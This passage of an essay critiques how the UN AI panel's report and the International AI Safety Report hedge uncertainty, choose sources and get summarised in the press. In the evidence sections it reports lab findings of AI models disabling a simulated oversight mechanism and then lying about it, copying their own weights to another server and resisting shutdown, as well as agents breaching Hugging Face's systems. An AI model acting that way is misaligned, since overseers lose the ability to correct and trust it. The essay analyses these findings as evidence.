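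The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had no measurable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure more, and also slightly reduced trust in the source. About 71 per cent of the people who saw no hedge trusted the figure more than the average reader of the vague sentence did. For the range, the share was 56 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The pattern was the same for migration, a contested topic, whatever readers already thought about it.

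The team then ran a trial on the BBC News website, in a story reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8 to 3.9 per cent. Some readers also saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent for the new rate, which meant that unemployment might not have risen at all. These readers considered the figure less certain but did not trust it or the statisticians any less.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for Covid statistics in 12 countries. In a follow-up study in Britain, giving a range for forecasts of the coming week's deaths did not reduce trust either. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in any of these experiments, so authors who hope that candour will win readers over may be disappointed. But they lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if they express it in numbers.

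These experiments used statistics with calculated margins of error. Readers might react differently to a panel that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 1 and 20 per cent. Some would take the range as a careful judgement, and others as a sign that the panel had no idea.

### Hedging in the AI reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "may" seven times and "could", "might" and "likely" once each in the executive summary of its preliminary report. The summary doesn't define any of these words, and the report's contents list has no section on uncertainty terms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain the scope, independence and review process of the *International AI Safety Report* in its opening pages, but not what "likely" or "plausible" mean. They use "could" three times and "likely" once in the one-page list of key developments. Officials who start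 at the front of either report therefore read these words without being told how probable an outcome each one implies.

The UN Panel uses "may" seven times, for very different claims. It estimates that using AI to sift the scientific literature "may have" already saved some researchers about 60 per cent of the work. It also writes that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits", and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel surely doesn't consider these equally probable, but the word "may" doesn't show readers which it considers more likely.

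No outcome can refute the Panel's statement that a catastrophe "may" happen, because the statement counts as a warning if the catastrophe happens and is still correct if it never does. "May" is also too vague to help a minister decide whether to buy a safeguard. A safeguard that costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage is worth buying if the chance of that damage is above 2 per cent (1/50), but "may" can describe a chance above or below 2 per cent.

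An author who writes "may" is safe from refutation and loses little or no credibility with readers. Kerr and colleagues mention earlier research in which hedges such as "may" and "possibly" made a statement seem more complex but no less credible. Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers hardly noticed "estimated" in front of a number.

"May" is properly used to point out a possibility that nobody has studied enough to rate. The UN Panel uses it this way when it remarks that novel risks "may arise from interactions between multiple agents", and a research funder could act on that remark. Some other hedges in the reports are even better. Bengio and colleagues don't define "likely" when they write that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%", but a survey could prove them wrong.

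The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the phrase "evidence is accumulating" about cases in which AI agents violate their instructions. The phrase indicates that known cases are increasing, but not how many there are. The number could have gone from two to four or from 2,000 to 4,000. It could also rise while agents become more obedient. If testers find 20 violations in 1,000 trials one year and 100 in 10,000 the next, the number of cases has grown fivefold, but the rate has halved from 2 to 1 per cent. Under the IPCC's rules, the Panel would have had to call the evidence limited, medium or robust, and to say how far researchers agree about it.

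Bengio and colleagues use a similar phrase, writing that "more evidence has emerged" of AI being used in real cyberattacks, but they add that the evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses. This lets readers judge the source, though they still don't know how much evidence there is.

In the same sentence about agents, the UN Panel says that there are "no scientific guarantees" that they will obey. Hardly any technology comes with such a guarantee. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of aircraft to be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours, but they don't require proof that such failures are impossible. Airliners are allowed to fly without a guarantee, so the lack of one alone isn't a reason to keep a technology off the market.

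The Panel's phrase is better read to mean that nobody can estimate an AI agent's failure rate the way engineers can estimate an aircraft's, from what they know about its parts. The Panel comes close to saying this in the previous sentence, where it notes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. "Nobody can yet put an upper limit on how often agents will disobey" would be a stronger and more useful finding than the lack of a guarantee, because it distinguishes AI agents from aircraft.

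The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar phrase. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The phrase describes the companies' decision to add safeguards unless the tests excluded the danger. That may be wise when the harm is so great, but it gives readers little information about how probable the danger is. A weak test rules out almost nothing, so a company with poor tests would reach the same result as one with a dangerous model.

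Readers cannot easily infer a missing confidence rating from the tone of a sentence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) describes a test in which three college-educated people guessed the confidence levels that had been removed from IPCC findings. They were right 36 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among the four levels. The sample is tiny, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, also got fewer than half right when it could not search for the answer.

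### One sentence in calibrated form

The UN Panel's sentence about agents and instructions could have read as follows. The figures are invented.

> Leading AI agents break an explicit safety instruction in 1 to 5 per cent of the tasks companies give them (medium confidence). Before the end of 2027, an agent in commercial use is likely (66–100 per cent) to break such an instruction and cause at least $10 million of damage.

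To write this, the Panel would have had to decide:

- which agents it meant, since a cheap older model and the latest one may behave very differently;
- what counts as a violation, because ignoring a word limit is a different matter from switching off a monitoring tool;
- whether laboratory tests, many of which researchers design to tempt a model into misbehaving, show anything about ordinary use;
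- how much damage matters, and by what date;
- whether it knew enough to give a probability at all.

Real incidents don't always fit such categories. In the Hugging Face breach that summer, the agents were under evaluation at OpenAI, but the systems they entered belonged to another company. A panel would have to say in advance whether an event like that counts as commercial use. Forty people might argue about that for a long time, and they would find it easier to agree on "evidence is accumulating".

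The two halves of the rewritten passage also need different kinds of support. The first gives a range for something researchers can measure now, and Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to attach a confidence level to such a range even if they cannot say how probable it is. The second gives the probability of a future event, which the guidance permits only with high or very high confidence in the estimate. Without that confidence, the Panel would have to drop the percentage and report only the state of the evidence. The published sentence combines present behaviour and future danger, so solid evidence about the behaviour can make the danger sound better established than it is.

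The IPCC guidance suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them as a group, because groups tend to become overconfident in a shared view. If an estimate specifies the event, the date and the probability, someone could also score it later.

### False precision and scenarios

Many experts would refuse, with good reason, to write the second half of that passage. Climate scientists can run their models many times and count how often a result appears, but nobody can do that for the first loss of control over an advanced AI system. A figure of 7 per cent for such an event would look like a measurement when it was somebody's guess, and newspapers would repeat it without its conditions.

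Words can also be a more honest choice than numbers when a panel is divided. Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that verbal terms help authors bridge their disagreements and show that a single value cannot sum up the uncertainty. But they suspect that readers often disagree more about what the words mean than the authors do about the science. In that case, the vague wording adds confusion to the experts' uncertainty.

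Scenarios are the main alternative. Each describes one way the future could go, and a government can look for policies that work acceptably in all of them without deciding which is most probable. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* presents scenarios alongside forecasts, drawing on new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

One way to use scenarios is to compare regrets. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best policy for that scenario. The table gives invented total costs, in billions of pounds, for a government with three options. Each total includes the cost of the policy itself and of any damage it fails to prevent.

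| Policy | Slow AI progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 | 55 |
| Testing and incident reporting | 10 | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

Testing and reporting is always close to the best choice, costing at most 10 billion more, and the government can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

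But the answer depends heavily on which scenarios the authors include. They might add a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 billion if the government did nothing, 500 billion with testing and 300 billion with licensing. The largest regret for testing would then rise to 200 billion, while for licensing it would stay at 40 billion, so licensing would now look best, however improbable the catastrophe was. Authors could therefore get the result they want on strict regulation by including or leaving out one extreme scenario.

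Probabilities can also reverse the original choice. If slow progress had a 90 per cent chance, steady progress 9 per cent and rapid progress 1 per cent, doing nothing would cost 2.8 billion on average and testing about 10.9 billion. A cautious government might still prefer testing, but it should know that it is paying for protection against an unlikely outcome. Officials who receive scenarios without probabilities will supply their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

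A panel can avoid the false precision of a single figure such as 7 per cent without resorting to "may". It can publish a wide range, or the spread of its members' estimates. It can also separate a condition from its consequence, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend. Experts might be confident that a system with certain abilities would be hard to control, but have little idea whether anyone will build one by 2030. Rating the two claims separately shows a government which one to watch.

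Under the IPCC's rules, authors should not assign a confidence level when scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it. They should instead rate the evidence and the agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. The UN Panel could treat its claim about catastrophic outcomes this way. If its members judged the evidence limited and the agreement low, they would have to print those ratings beside the warning. The warning would sound much less alarming than "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" does alone, but a minister would know how much research supported it.

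## Which evidence is let in

A panel could rate its confidence in every sentence and still mislead readers if it relied on the wrong studies. Readers can look up the evidence it cites but can't see what it passed over.

### Rules for choosing sources

In a systematic review, the team selects studies mostly by following a protocol, then reports how many it found, how many it rejected and why. If 200 papers meet the protocol's criteria and 150 of them find no effect, the team has to count all 150. Experts who select papers by judgement could leave out those 150 and cite the other 50 accurately.

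Reviewers of AI research can rarely rely on journals alone, because so much of the material is grey literature, such as company reports, blog posts and preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some reviewers admit grey literature under fixed rules. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI in software development, sorts its sources into four tiers. It treats peer-reviewed papers as primary evidence and preprints as provisional. Industry reports are supplementary, and carry a warning where a company may have paid for research on its own product. The review uses blog posts and vendors' documents only to show what practitioners are talking about.

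*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by giving an AI instructions in plain language, uses 123 sources, 21 of them from vendors and online communities. Its rules require flagging vendors' material wherever it appears, and any important empirical claim that rests on a single source without peer review. Such rules still involve judgement. The review ranks newspapers and magazines in the same top tier as peer-reviewed papers, which many scientists would dispute, but readers can at least see the ranking and disagree with it.

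The AI assessments have looser rules. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) promised to cite only "high-quality sources", peer-reviewed or not. Its criteria included clearly described methods, open discussion of limitations and influence in the scientific community. These criteria can keep out bad studies, but authors can still overlook good studies that contradict their views.

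For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and put an asterisk beside references with ties to the AI industry. They cite five references, two with asterisks, for their statement that leading models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Readers can therefore see that some of the evidence comes from companies describing their own models.

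The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not use such marks. Its account of how it worked gives the number of meetings but no search method, cut-off date or standard that sources had to meet. The panel says only that it "exercised full discretion" over what to include.

### Five runs in a hundred

Authors can also report selectively from a single study. Suppose researchers give an AI agent the same task 100 times, and it breaks a safety rule in five runs. A report can describe those five runs accurately and vividly without mentioning the other 95. The description would be the same whether there had been ten runs or ten thousand, so readers can't tell from it how often the agent breaks the rule.

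| Runs with a violation | Total runs | Observed rate | Plausible range for the true rate (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2–11% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.02–0.12% |

A low violation rate can still be a cause for concern. If agents carry out a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 violations a day. A minister needs to know the rate to calculate that total.

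Authors can also choose which rates to report. Suppose an agent misbehaves 5 per cent of the time in each of 20 scenarios, and researchers run each scenario 20 times. There is a 79 per cent chance that at least one scenario will, by luck, show three or more violations, a rate of at least 15 per cent. Authors who cite only the scenario with the highest rate would then make the problem look at least three times as common as it is. The UN Panel writes that attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in "up to 84%" of attempts, but it doesn't give the average or the lowest rate.

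Neither AI report gives a rate for some of the most disturbing laboratory findings. The UN Panel states in its executive summary that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but doesn't say how many systems did so or in what share of trials. The Panel later discusses models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, citing a 2024 survey of examples of AI deception, which can show that deception happens but not how often.

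Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Again, they don't report how often this happened, but they do mention the instruction that provoked the behaviour. They add that current systems don't consistently behave like this in ordinary use, and that those that do so in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

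At least some of the rates have been published. Both descriptions match experiments that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, published in December 2024. OpenAI reported Apollo's results for one of the models, o1, in a safety document that month. The model tried to switch off the oversight in 5 per cent of cases and to copy itself in 2 per cent. Here the company's document was more informative than the independent assessment.

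### How the Himalayan glaciers came to vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC wrongly stated in its volume on climate impacts that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The chapter's source was a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation organisation. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, whose reporter had interviewed the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Hasnain led a working group on Himalayan glaciers at the time, but the group's own report did not contain the date. He later said that no peer-reviewed journal would have accepted such a speculative figure.

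A remark to a journalist became an IPCC finding eight years later. Nobody added evidence in that time, but the claim looked more authoritative each time somebody repeated it.

The next sentence in the IPCC chapter made a worse mistake, saying the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. In a letter to *Science* in January 2010, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues traced those areas to a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. But Kotlyakov had given the year as 2350, and was writing about all the glaciers outside the polar regions. The same section of the IPCC chapter put the Himalayan glaciers at about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres, so anyone who converted the units could have caught the mistake. Cogley and colleagues also calculated that the glaciers could disappear by 2035 only if they lost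 ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as in the four decades before.

The IPCC already required authors to check the quality of grey literature before using it. During the review, the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, but the authors kept it. The IPCC acknowledged the error only in January 2010, and then tightened its procedures.

The false date took up one paragraph in a volume of nearly 1,000 pages and did not appear in the summary for policymakers. The volume on physical science, whose authors included glacier specialists, did not make the claim. Banning grey literature would have prevented the error, but so would checking the source WWF cited.

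### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Excluding unpublished evidence can also change a conclusion. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard.

IARC admits only publicly available evidence. EFSA also used studies that manufacturers had commissioned to get glyphosate approved, most of which outsiders could not read. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and the weedkillers that farmers spray, which contain other ingredients. EFSA judged glyphosate alone, because under European law the EU approves the active substance and each country then authorises the products.

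The two bodies also answered different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, without estimating how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. EFSA also had to decide how much is safe, and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. This difference between hazard and risk is not the whole explanation, though commentators often treat it as such, because EFSA denied that there was a hazard at all. The experts also read some of the same mouse studies differently. IARC gave weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose rose, while EFSA compared each dosed group with the untreated mice and found no significant difference.

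The choice of sources can settle a question almost by itself. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing glyphosate's manufacturer, compared the evidence on genetic damage used by IARC with that used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA relied mostly on manufacturers' unpublished studies, 99 per cent of which were negative. IARC relied mostly on journal articles, and 83 of the 118 were positive. Neither set is a fair sample, since manufacturers want negative results and journals tend to prefer positive ones.

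IARC's rule also kept out reassuring evidence that no manufacturer had paid for. The publicly funded Agricultural Health Study has followed more than 50,000 American pesticide users. Its unpublished data showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that worried IARC most. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC group and had worked on the study, knew of these data and had testified that they would have made the classification less likely. The group could not consider them because they did not appear in a journal until November 2017.

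Publication in a journal also does not prove that research is independent. In late 2025 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a much-cited review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. One reason was evidence that employees of Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had helped write the review without being named as authors.

### A developer's word

In section 2.1 of its preliminary report, the UN Panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Yet twenty pages later, the report's box on "dangerous cybercapabilities" relies heavily on a developer's own claims.

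The box is about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws in software. The examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which programs around the world use to process video. The Panel cites three sources:

- Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to secure important software;
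- a blog post by the developers of the Firefox browser at Mozilla, a partner that had early access to the model;
- a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which supports only a remark about biological and other physical threats.

Of the five bullet points that list results, only the one on Firefox has a reference. The Panel states all five as fact, without writing "according to Anthropic".

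The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer made much the same complaint in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a July 2026 post on the blog flyingpenguin. Ottenheimer is right that nearly everything in the box comes from the developer or a partner, but gets some details wrong. Ottenheimer lists an Anthropic technical report among the box's sources, but the Panel cites it only elsewhere. Ottenheimer also claims that the evidence stops with Anthropic's launch on 7 April, but Mozilla's post dates from May.

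This matters more for some claims than for others. OpenBSD's programmers can check their own code for the flaw, and Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of holes in its own browser. Outsiders can much less easily check that a model worked "autonomously", or find out how many attempts it needed and how many false alarms it raised. A tool that finds one real flaw for every ten reports would greatly help defenders, but one that finds a real flaw in every 10,000 would overwhelm them with useless work. The box lists the successes but not the false alarms. Anthropic's interest is also unusual, because a warning that its model is dangerous also advertises how capable the model is.

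The Panel's Firefox figures are also inconsistent. It describes a "1,000% surge" in the rate at which Mozilla discovered vulnerabilities, from roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. That is an increase of 1,300 to 2,000 per cent, so the Panel understated the change. The number of fixes also depends on how many engineers were working on them, not only on how many flaws the model found.

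Company claims also appear elsewhere in the report. The Panel writes that "AI developers" reportedly generate 75 per cent of their new code with AI, but cites only a blog post by the chief executive of Google. It credits a medical assistant in "a national digital health application" with 93 per cent diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a foreign rival. It names neither product, and its source is a trade-press article about an assistant from the health business of Sber, a Russian bank.

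The Panel is more careful about the spread of AI. It warns about "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and supports its own statement that adoption has grown quickly with a message OpenAI issued when it raised $110 billion from investors. But it labels the source a "company communication" and adds in a footnote that no provider publishes a comparable figure across platforms.

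### References that lead back, or nowhere

The glacier error spread because each document borrowed from the one before. The two big AI reports have a milder version of this problem. The UN Panel took the evidence dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio's other assessment, so an official who finds the idea in both might cite two international bodies to support it. The harm is limited because the evidence dilemma is an argument, which readers can judge for themselves, whereas they had to look up the source to judge the 2035 date.

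The UN Panel cites the 2026 edition of that report seven times, under two reference numbers because it is listed twice. More than 30 other works also appear at least twice, so the 386 references represent fewer than 350 works. Panel members also cite themselves. For example, the estimate that over 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems comes from a preprint by a team that included Anna Korhonen, one of the Panel's 40 members. People get onto such panels because they have published important research, so a ban on self-citation would be foolish, but the Panel could mark these references the way Bengio and colleagues mark those with industry ties.

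References 345 and 346 give the same web address for papers with different titles and authors. The address leads to the second, Okafor's *Multilingual NLP for African Healthcare* (2025). A web search for the other title, *Healthcare NLP for African Languages*, finds no such paper. Somebody may have garbled a real reference, or a language model may have invented one, as they sometimes do. The Panel's claim that AI translation for African patients suffers from bias and errors doesn't depend on the untraceable reference, because five others support the same sentence.

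A reference on education is more misleading. The Panel writes that pupils have gained from "AI tools" where teachers were well prepared, and cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child. That study was a randomised trial of ordinary laptops in more than 300 primary schools in rural Peru, so it provides no evidence about AI. It also found no improvement in mathematics or language scores, though pupils did somewhat better on tests of general cognitive skills.

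The Panel also missed a useful review of language technology for public health in Africa, by Hu (2025) and several colleagues, again including Korhonen. Of the 54 studies they found, only eight tried to evaluate effects on health, and two showed a benefit. The Panel's box on neglected languages lacks totals of this kind. Because the team searched grey literature as well as journals, it also found that companies and non-governmental organisations were building more usable applications than academics were, though only for a few major languages.

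### What the mandate leaves out

Assessments leave out some evidence because governments have ruled out the subject. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military uses, so the Panel doesn't assess autonomous weapons, or the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military.

The boundary between civilian and military uses is hard to apply to AI. A model that finds flaws in an operating system can do so for a bank, a criminal or an army. The Panel is allowed to report the capability and its civilian uses, but not to examine what armed forces are likely to do with it, even though that could be the greater danger for some governments.

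The Panel explains the exclusion of military AI on page 45. In the executive summary, it says only that it concentrates on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. Someone who reads only the summary could conclude that the experts had considered military AI and found it less urgent, when their mandate didn't allow them to consider it.

Evidence can also be missing without anyone having decided to leave it out. The Panel acknowledges that economists have studied AI mainly in rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and that policies based on this research may not suit the places where most of the world's workers live. A protocol would not solve this, because authors can only include studies that exist.

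### The case for admitting company evidence

Assessors of AI have good reasons for using sources that other fields would reject. One is that peer review is slow. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, posted its measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. The Panel also cites the peer-reviewed version, which appeared in conference proceedings dated 2026. If the length of those tasks doubles every four to seven months, it grows roughly three- to sixfold in ten months, so policymakers who waited for peer review would have been reading about much weaker systems than the ones in use.

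A journals-only rule would also remove a large part of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that this leaves out a significant portion of the work on AI safety, including online forum discussions that are central for some researchers. Much of the missing work comes from outside companies. Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research often publish on their own websites, so a ban on grey literature would exclude some of the best checks on what companies claim.

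Companies hold data nobody else has, such as records of how people use their products and tests of unreleased models. The model in the cyber box was not available to the public when the Panel was writing. If the Panel had refused all company evidence, it would have said almost nothing about one of the year's most important developments in computer security, and ministers would have had to rely on the company's announcement without expert comment. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and companies might publish less about their models' failures if assessors ignored what they disclosed.

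These are good arguments for admitting company evidence, but they don't justify presenting it as independent. Ottenheimer wants the Panel to admit no claim about what AI can do to a UN assessment "on vendor citation alone". That would be too strict for a model that only its developer and a few partners can test. The rule in *Vibe Coding*, which admits such a claim but flags it, would suit the Panel better. Following it would take little time even on a three-month schedule, since the Panel would only have had to add "Anthropic reports that" to most of the claims in the cyber box.

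## From full report to summary and headline

Most officials and journalists who open the UN Panel's preliminary report will read only its three-page executive summary. The summary has no references and doesn't identify the sections that support its claims. A reader who doubts a figure has to search the full report for it, and will sometimes find a different figure there.

The table shows three claims by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as they appear in the body of the report and in the summary, with the source the Panel cites for each.

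| Subject | Body | Executive summary | Cited source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new" | A study of American job titles from 1940 to 2018 |
| Materials research | Self-driving laboratories showed more than tenfold "data throughput" | Agentic AI brought a more than tenfold increase "in the speed of materials discovery" | An experiment on one material, compared with earlier self-driving laboratories |
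| Chatbots and deaths | "Court cases allege" that chatbots' failures led to deaths | Flattering chatbots are linked to severe incidents, "including documented deaths" | A news story about a lawsuit |

### Three claims and their sources

The jobs figure comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), in which the economist David Autor and three colleagues linked new job titles to American census data. The census takes place in years ending in zero, so they could not have started from 1945. The wrong start year does little harm, but omitting the country matters more, because a minister in Bangladesh or Kenya could mistake a figure about one rich country for a fact about the world economy.

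In the summary, the Panel uses the figure to support the hope that technology will create new jobs. But Autor and colleagues also found that since about 1980, inventions that automate work have cut demand for labour more than they did before, while inventions that assist workers have not raised it any more than before. The Panel doesn't mention this in either place.

The claim about materials was even less accurate. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software picks the next one. Fernando Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) kept the ingredients flowing and measured continuously, whereas earlier systems had waited for each reaction to settle. In making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, they collected at least ten times as much data as earlier self-driving laboratories had. Those laboratories were automated too, so the gain came from the new way of measuring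 and can't be credited to AI agents.

Collecting data ten times faster also speeds up discovery by less than ten times. If measurement takes up half of a project and the rest stays the same, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast.

The deaths are harder to judge. The people in these cases did die, so "documented deaths" is literally true, but the families' lawsuits have yet to establish that chatbots contributed. The Panel was already inconsistent in the body of the report, where the main takeaway of the section on child safety mentions "documented cases of serious harm including death" but a key point on the same page includes only the allegation. The Panel used the stronger wording in the summary. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, a UN News guide to the report, then wrote of AI systems reinforcing harmful beliefs and "leading to mental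 health crises, including suicide", which presents the allegation as an established cause. The courts may yet agree with the families, but an official drafting rules for companion chatbots should know that the question is open.

A fourth claim seems to combine separate findings from Rwanda and Kenya. According to the summary, front-line health workers use AI tools "adapted to local languages" to deliver better care. In the body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that health workers in Rwanda responded positively to a tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, while studies in Kenya found improved outcomes with a similar tool in English.

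The Panel gives two more figures only in the summary. It writes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has covered more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers use the results. Google DeepMind publishes similar figures, so these are probably not invented, but a reader of the UN report can't tell where they came from. The summary also states as fact that conversational AI has "over a billion" weekly users. The only support in the body is the footnote on the lack of comparable figures, where the Panel reports that ChatGPT alone was approaching a billion. Adding up the companies' figures wouldn't give the total number of users, because many people use more than one chatbot.

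### What the summary leaves out

Near the end of the report, the Panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to jobs, and how much it would help someone create a pandemic. The Panel left this list out of the summary, although it would have fitted into one paragraph. People who read only the summary learn that novices may misuse AI in biotechnology, but not that the Panel considers the extent of the biological risk poorly understood.

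Some omissions made the summary more reliable. The Panel dropped several of the body's weakest claims, including those about the share of code that AI developers generate with AI and the accuracy of a medical assistant, which it had based on a company blog and a trade magazine. It also dropped the statement that deepfakes had "heavily influenced" elections. The Panel acknowledges in a box elsewhere in the body that experts dispute some of these cases.

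The summary is also more careful in places. In the body, the Panel writes that AI "can cut" the work of screening scientific papers by roughly 60 per cent in some settings. In the summary, AI "may have reduced" it by that much. The source is a single study in the *Journal of Dentistry*, so the weaker wording is better. The body describes AI deception as "increasingly observed in practice" and gives the example of models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown. The summary adds that these violations took place "in laboratory settings".

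Of the four claims that changed in the summary, the ones on jobs, materials and health care now make AI look more beneficial, and only the one on deaths makes it look more dangerous. Haste explains this pattern better than a plan to frighten people would. Maria Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript of the launch.

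At the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the full report only in English and French, so officials who read neither language couldn't make these comparisons.

### The press release and the launch

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI opened its press release of 1 July with a warning that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. In the report, the Panel wrote that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace". "Cannot" implies that safeguards will never catch up, even with more money or better laws. The report leaves that possibility open, since the Panel calls the problem of evidence "serious but not insurmountable" and the summary ends with steps that governments could take.

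The release lists the seven subjects covered but contains hardly any findings, and it has nothing on breast screening, crop forecasts or the labour market. Four quotations fill much of the space. In one, Ressa calls the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Whether a risk is too high depends on what people value. The summary mentions catastrophic outcomes but contains no such judgement and doesn't refer to the species.

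António Guterres was more careful to show which opinions were his own. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he left the findings to the co-chairs and introduced his own remarks with "let me draw a single lesson". He told governments "Do not wait", taking a side on the evidence dilemma, which the Panel had left open. A Secretary-General may take a side, but listeners could easily have mistaken his position for one of the Panel's findings.

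According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa also described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". This implies that all 40 members accept every finding and that the true level of concern is higher than the report's. But under the Panel's disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point. Some findings may therefore go beyond what some members believe, and for those members the report would not be "the floor of our concern", as Ressa also put it.

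Bengio also stressed uncertainty at the same briefing. He said AI companies could "hit a wall" next month or progress could continue at an exponential rate, and governments needed decisions that would hold up either way. These remarks were closer to the report than most of what the speakers said that day, but they contained no single prediction that reporters could put in a headline.

### The headlines of July

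Reuters wrote one of the most widely available stories, and Pakistan's Express Tribune published a version of it as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The opening sentence says there are "no guarantees" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The wording closely follows Bengio's quotation in the press release, but the reporter attributed it to the Panel as a whole.

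The Jerusalem Post ran the same text under a different headline, about AI outpacing scientific understanding and government policy. But the page's title, which search engines and shared links usually display, was *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Nobody on the Panel had warned of harm to science. Whoever wrote the title had probably tried to combine "scientific understanding" and "catastrophic harm" in one line.

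Xinhua, by contrast, announced in its headline only that the Panel had released a preliminary report on AI governance. Its story included Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm, but not the reference to "our species" in Ressa's quotation. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* led with the benefits. These few examples can't show what most of the world's press did, but they do show that the report didn't force outlets to write alarming headlines.

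Journalists also preserved some caveats. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, specified that the AI systems that resisted shutdown did so in controlled laboratory settings. The Express Tribune reported that it remains unclear whether productivity gains will spread to the wider economy or affect jobs. This second caveat is in the body of the report but not in the executive summary, so a minister who read only the summary would have missed it.

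The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarised the finding about the growth of AI's abilities less well. The finding rests on measurements by METR, which defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it. METR's standard figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The panel's summary cites "one study" of "certain software tasks" for the doubling of this length and predicts that agents will soon do days or weeks of programming work if the rate continues, but it doesn't mention the 50 per cent success rate.

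UN News reported the prediction without the "if". Reuters described the length of certain software tasks as the "task complexity" of AI in general. The Panel is partly responsible for that word, because it wrote in a chart caption in the body of the report that METR measures "complexity". A long task can be simple, such as renaming 5,000 files by hand, and a short one can be very hard.

### The September brief

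*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, deals with an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems. "Misalignment" means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

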